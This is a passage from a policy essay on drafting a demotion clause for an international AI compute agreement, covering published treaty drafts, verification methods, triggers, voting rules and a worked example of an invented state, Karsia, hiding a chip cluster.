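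Material benefits are easier to make large, but a leading AI power may already have most of them. A country with its own chips, data centres and researchers needs less from other members, so being outside is worth more to it. If O were 70 for Karsia instead of 30, the members could take away only a tenth of its benefits before it preferred to leave, and the largest breach they could deter would be worth 24. Making demotion longer or more certain would help only a little, because Karsia would be just 10 a year better off inside than outside. To punish Karsia effectively and still keep it in the agreement, the other members would first have to give it something valuable that it could not make or buy.

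## Writing a demotion clause for an AI agreement

No international AI agreement in force in December 2026 appears to give inspectors access to data centres. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it but relies on their own reports. The United States and China are still discussing much smaller steps. Before President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' talks included a proposal to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents (TechSpot, *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents*, 2026). Two months later, Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that arrangements acceptable to both countries would need more research and testing.

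A drafter therefore has to start from agreements that researchers have written for governments that have not asked for them.

### What the published drafts do about a breach

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and smaller runs above 10^22 would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

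Under the draft agreement, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide whether a state had broken the rules. It could then order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The draft does not provide for suspending a state's rights. Ordinary members would have few rights to lose, since the Council could amend the agreement without them and would choose which of them to invite to its discussions.

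A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters, and after leaving it could still face Protective Actions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the procedures for disputes and withdrawal as alternatives to military conflict. In a conference version published in July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

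*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could still respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired the chips to catch up. Shorter notice also makes joining easier to accept, but it gives the other members less time to negotiate with a state that is leaving because they punished it.

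Another proposal, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes an agreement that would start without the superpowers. Each red line would have a fixed penalty for crossing it, from export controls up to complete economic isolation. Members would impose penalties together so that the punished state could not easily retaliate against one of them. These penalties apply to countries outside the verification system. A drafter can borrow the fixed scale, but it does not address withdrawal by a member already under inspection, which has more to withdraw from than an outsider does.

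### Which checks survive if a state leaves

A state that leaves can end only the checks that need its consent, so the drafter should know which those are.

A chip register follows each AI chip from the factory to a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and that one, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. The countries that host these companies could count most of the chips a state buys without asking that state. They could not follow the chips after delivery or count chips made in the state's own factories. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

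Satellites can find large sites. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. A thousand chips need only the kind of cooling a hospital or supermarket has, and a hundred fit in a shipping container. These limits apply when nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought a state with enough chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000.

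At a known site, inspectors can check much more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use people: national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. The technological layers still need years of engineering. Whistleblower programmes could start almost immediately, but they depend on somebody being willing to talk.

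Power sensors have advanced since then. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a meter outside the chips detected training that an operator had hidden within a permitted workload, such as answering users' questions. Over a long run, it caught most cases within a day. But someone has to install the meter, and a state that leaves the agreement can unplug it.

| Method | What it can reveal | Does it need the state's consent? |
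|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large sites with unusual cooling | No |
| National intelligence | Secret purchases, projects and sites | No |
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips a state has | Not for imports, but yes for chips it makes itself |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false declarations | Not if they can get abroad, but yes for protection at home |
| Aircraft and drones | Closer views of a suspected site | Yes, for its airspace |
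| Electricity records | Large loads that hardly vary | Yes, through its power companies |
| Inspections and interviews | Equipment, records and staff accounts | Yes |
| Power meters and network taps | What the chips at a known site are doing | Yes |
| Features built into chips | What a chip has computed, or whether it may run | Yes for reading its records, but possibly not for blocking it |

If chips have a built-in feature that requires a new licence every month, and other countries issue the licences, the chips of a state that leaves the agreement will stop working. Baker and colleagues warn that those countries could also use this as a weapon, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Companies usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

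### The trigger

A fixed formula suits failures that anyone can check, such as a declaration that is sixty days late or an inspection team that has not been let in after 24 hours. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. Without that rule, a guilty state would do better to keep inspectors out than to let them find the evidence.

Establishing that a state carried out a forbidden training run takes a technical finding, not a formula, and technical tests make mistakes. Suppose inspectors monitor 500 sites and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year. They should expect five false alarms a year, so an alarm should lead to an inspection before any penalty. If a finding requires two independent kinds of evidence, each with the same error rate, the expected number falls to one every twenty years.

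The stricter standard also lets more violations through. If each method catches 80% of real violations, both will catch only 64%. That weakens deterrence by making punishment less likely, but a state demoted because of a faulty meter might reasonably leave, and others would sympathise with it.

A vote is the least predictable trigger, because governments will consider their alliances as well as the evidence. It works better as a safeguard that lets members stop a penalty triggered by a technical finding.

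### Who decides and who can block

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council acts only by consensus, even on inspections of suspected sites, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting each of them run its own verification and see all the information that the agreement's technical body collects. But they would have no agreed way to penalize each other based on what they learned.

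A drafter could instead let an independent technical panel make the finding. The penalty would take effect fifteen days later unless a majority of the parties, excluding the accused state, voted to stop it. Requiring a two-thirds vote to stop the penalty would make it more likely to take effect, but it could then stand even if 60% of those parties opposed it, and the punished state would certainly cite that opposition.

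The World Trade Organization has a stronger version of this rule. Its members must accept a ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But the United States has refused to approve new judges for the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A losing state can now leave a case unresolved by appealing to a body with no judges. In an AI agreement, panel members should therefore stay in office until their successors take over, and no single state should be able to block an appointment.

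If the two leading powers refuse to join without a veto, the drafter could give them one over sanctions and the seizure of hardware but not over the milder penalties. Article 19 of the UN Charter is a precedent for a penalty that is not subject to a veto.

### Which rights go and which stay

A right is suitable for withdrawal if the state would miss it and the inspectors would not.

| Right or duty | During demotion | Reason |
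|---|---|---|
| Votes and offices | Lost | Inspectors do not need them |
| Shared computing power | Lost | It is valuable, and the others can cut it off in a day |
| Other parties' confidential data and research | Lost | They could help a cheating state |
| Purchases of AI chips | Limited to monitored sites | A complete ban would remove a major reason to stay |
| Warnings of dangerous AI incidents | Kept | An accident in one country can harm the rest |
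| Declarations and inspections | Kept | The penalty is meant to preserve them |
| A technical contact | Kept | Inspectors need someone to arrange visas, keys and records |
| Attending meetings and answering findings | Kept | The panel may be wrong |

Because a vote is worth so little, most of the penalty's force has to come from losing access to shared computing power and data. These benefits do not exist yet, so the members would first have to build a common data centre or reserve time on their own machines. The clause would also be weak against a country that made little use of the shared machines.

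The inspectorate should keep a reserve that covers at least a year of inspections in a demoted state, in case that state stops paying its dues, as South Africa did.

### Inspection without a vote

Inspectors would enter a country's most valuable and secret sites under rules its delegates could no longer help make. Its government could fairly call this illegitimate, especially if its rivals supplied the inspectors and voted to widen the searches.

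One reply is that the state accepted both the inspections and the penalty when it joined. Syria, for instance, still had to admit chemical weapons inspectors after losing its vote. Having a vote would not normally let a state refuse an inspection. The demoted state could still challenge the evidence, accompany the inspectors and help choose them from an approved list.

This reply is weaker when the rules change after the demotion. The clause could promise that no new kind of inspection would apply to the state until it could vote again. Freezing the limits on computing power as well would be risky. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after a state's demotion, a run at the old limit could produce a capability that needed nine times as much computing when the state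 was demoted. Changes to numerical limits should therefore still bind the demoted state, as long as they bind everyone else equally.

The objection is much stronger against the MIRI draft itself. Under its rules, every member except the United States and China would accept inspections without ever having had a vote in the Council that governs them. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power over AI lies, and they allow for more Council members. Their argument is practical and does little to answer the complaint about fairness. A government that never had a say in the rules would also find it easier to justify leaving.

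### Rival governments

The clause should use demotion only for breaches of the agreement and deal with disputed credentials separately. If a coup leaves two governments claiming a state's seat, inspectors should work with whichever authority controls each site, and the agreement should state that this does not imply recognition. The authority with the seat would keep the vote but could not grant or refuse access to sites it does not control.

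The MIRI draft suggests something similar for Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Taiwan could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear sites, without joining as a state.

### How rights return

The decision that demotes a state should list what the state must do to recover its rights, with each item specific enough for the panel to check. "Move the 10,000 chips to a monitored site" is better than "restore confidence". Once the panel confirms that the state has completed the list, its rights should return automatically unless the other parties vote to extend the penalty.

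If a state regained its full status as soon as it ended a violation, it would lose little by cheating in secret for as long as possible. A minimum term of demotion solves this problem but gives the state less reason to return to compliance quickly. The term could be four years, reduced to two if the state promptly discloses everything about the violation. The parties should also be able to shorten the term after a real change of government, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had to arrange specially for Syria.

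These choices could produce a clause like this:

1. A party breaches this clause if it refuses inspectors entry for 24 hours, files a declaration sixty days late, hides a chip cluster or carries out a forbidden training run.
2. The technical panel decides whether a party has hidden a cluster or a run. It needs two independent kinds of evidence, hears the party's answer and publishes its reasons.
3. While the panel investigates, the party switches off the suspected site and preserves its records. The other parties pause its chip deliveries and its access to shared computing power.
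4. Fifteen days after the panel confirms a breach, the party loses its votes, offices, shared computing power and access to other parties' data, unless a majority of the others objects.
5. The party continues to admit inspectors, file declarations and maintain a technical contact. It may attend meetings and challenge findings.
6. Its rights return after four years, or two if it makes a full and prompt disclosure, once the panel confirms that it has corrected the breach.
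7. A party that gives notice of withdrawal remains open to inspection for twelve months.

### Karsia hides a cluster

Suppose Karsia, the invented country from earlier sections, has signed an agreement with this clause. Karsia has some good universities and a few data centres but makes no AI chips. Membership is worth 100 a year to it: 55 for the right to buy chips, 30 for shared computing power, 10 for other parties' data and 5 for its votes and offices. As before, it loses 20 a year by complying, being outside would be worth 30, and a forbidden training run would gain it 60.

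If demoted, Karsia would lose 45 a year for four years, or 180 in total. The true chance of detection and demotion is 0.6, so its expected loss from a violation is 108 and it should comply. But its defence ministry believes the chance is only 0.3, which puts the expected loss at 54, and the government decides to go ahead with the violation.

Over two years, front companies buy 10,000 H100s and install them in a disused paper mill, a sensible hiding place because paper mills use a lot of electricity at all hours. But the sales records show 10,000 chips that do not appear at any declared site. An engineer from the mill escapes abroad, and satellite images show the building giving off heat although it no longer makes paper.

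The technical body asks for an explanation, and Karsia replies five days later that the mill is mining cryptocurrency. Inspectors arrive, and Karsia refuses to let them in for 24 hours, which is already a breach under the clause. Karsia admits them two weeks later, after removing the storage drives. The chips and their cabling are still there, and the power company's records show four months of steady use. Together with the engineer's testimony, this is enough for a finding. No majority objects, so Karsia loses its votes, offices, shared computing power and data.

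If Karsia complies, it moves the chips to a monitored site and gives up the trained model. Inspectors can account for every chip but cannot prove that nobody kept a copy of the model. Because Karsia refused the inspectors entry and removed evidence, it has to wait the full four years. It now gets 35 a year from the agreement, which is still more than the 30 it would get outside it.

Whether Karsia complies depends on what it could do with its chips after leaving. If it could use them for further training runs, being outside the agreement would be worth 55, as in the earlier example, and the government would probably leave. If the chips needed monthly licences from other countries, they would soon stop working and that advantage would disappear. The other members can therefore influence Karsia's choice more by disabling its chips than by taking away more of its votes or data.

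If Karsia leaves, the clause requires another twelve months of inspections, and the MIRI draft would also make it give up or disable its large clusters. A government leaving to keep a cluster is unlikely to comply with either requirement. The other states would lose the inspectors, meters and electricity records, but would still have satellites, intelligence and chip sales data. They would also know that Karsia had 10,000 chips, though it could divide these among ten buildings with ordinary cooling.

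Without new supplies, those chips would become obsolete or fail within several years. But if research elsewhere kept making training three times more efficient each year, after two years they could do work that once needed 90,000 chips. The MIRI draft restricts research partly for this reason. The other members would benefit from waiting only if that restriction worked.

### The same cluster in a leading AI power

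Now suppose the cluster belongs to the United States or China. It might be ten times as large, and it would be harder to find because the country has many legitimate data centres, some of them military. The MIRI draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, which would also be the obvious places to hide forbidden work. If the country is China, the register might miss chips made in Chinese factories.

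The other power may still learn of the cluster through intelligence and ask for an inspection. The accused power can veto that request under the MIRI draft but not under the clause above, so it must either admit the inspectors or openly breach the agreement.

The penalty that follows has to be small, because a power that needs little from the other members would soon prefer to leave the agreement. Finke assumes that great powers would have few material reasons to comply and would do so mainly to protect their reputations.

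A leading power's strongest reason to comply is that its rival is complying too. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if each side were confident enough that the other was also constrained. If either country found that the other had a hidden cluster, it could threaten to resume its own large training runs. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties may already allow this, since it lets any party suspend a treaty for itself if another party's serious breach radically changes every party's position.

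That threat could end the agreement and restart the race it was meant to prevent. The clause could therefore require the rival to begin with smaller steps, such as withholding research and technical help. It should not allow the rival to close its own sites to inspectors in retaliation, because both sides would then know less when they were most suspicious.

The accused power would probably comply if it had hidden the cluster as insurance against its rival cheating and still valued the rival's restraint. It would probably leave the agreement if it believed it was close to a decisive lead in AI. The middle-power proposal concedes that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower at that point. For this case, Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices that members could install in advance, such as switches that let each power permanently disable the other's chips. Both governments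 would be reluctant to accept such a switch, since a rival or a hacker might use it during an unrelated crisis.

### Harm before the penalty

A training run can finish before any penalty takes effect. The times below assume that each H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second and that the cluster uses 40% of this capacity.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations | Time for a run 100 times larger |
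|---|---|---|
| 16, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Under the MIRI draft, a state has five days to answer a concern and another 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Council asks. Karsia's 10,000 chips could pass the limit twice in that time, and the fifteen-day delay in the clause above is even longer. Once trained, the model is a file that Karsia can copy, hide or give to an ally, and taking away Karsia's rights later will not recover it.

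Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, so passing it would not by itself be a catastrophe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the limit allows. A run a hundred times above the limit would occupy Karsia's cluster for ten months, so the others would have a reasonable chance of finding it. But the danger per operation rises as methods improve, and a leading power with 100,000 hidden chips could finish the same run in a month.

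That is why the clause orders the site to switch off and preserve its records before the panel decides. If the suspicion proves wrong, the state will have lost some weeks of computing, and the members should compensate it. The order helps only if the members know about the site and the state obeys. Demotion is too slow against a state that disobeys and could finish a dangerous system within days. The other members would then have to disable its chips remotely, if they had arranged this beforehand, or consider force.
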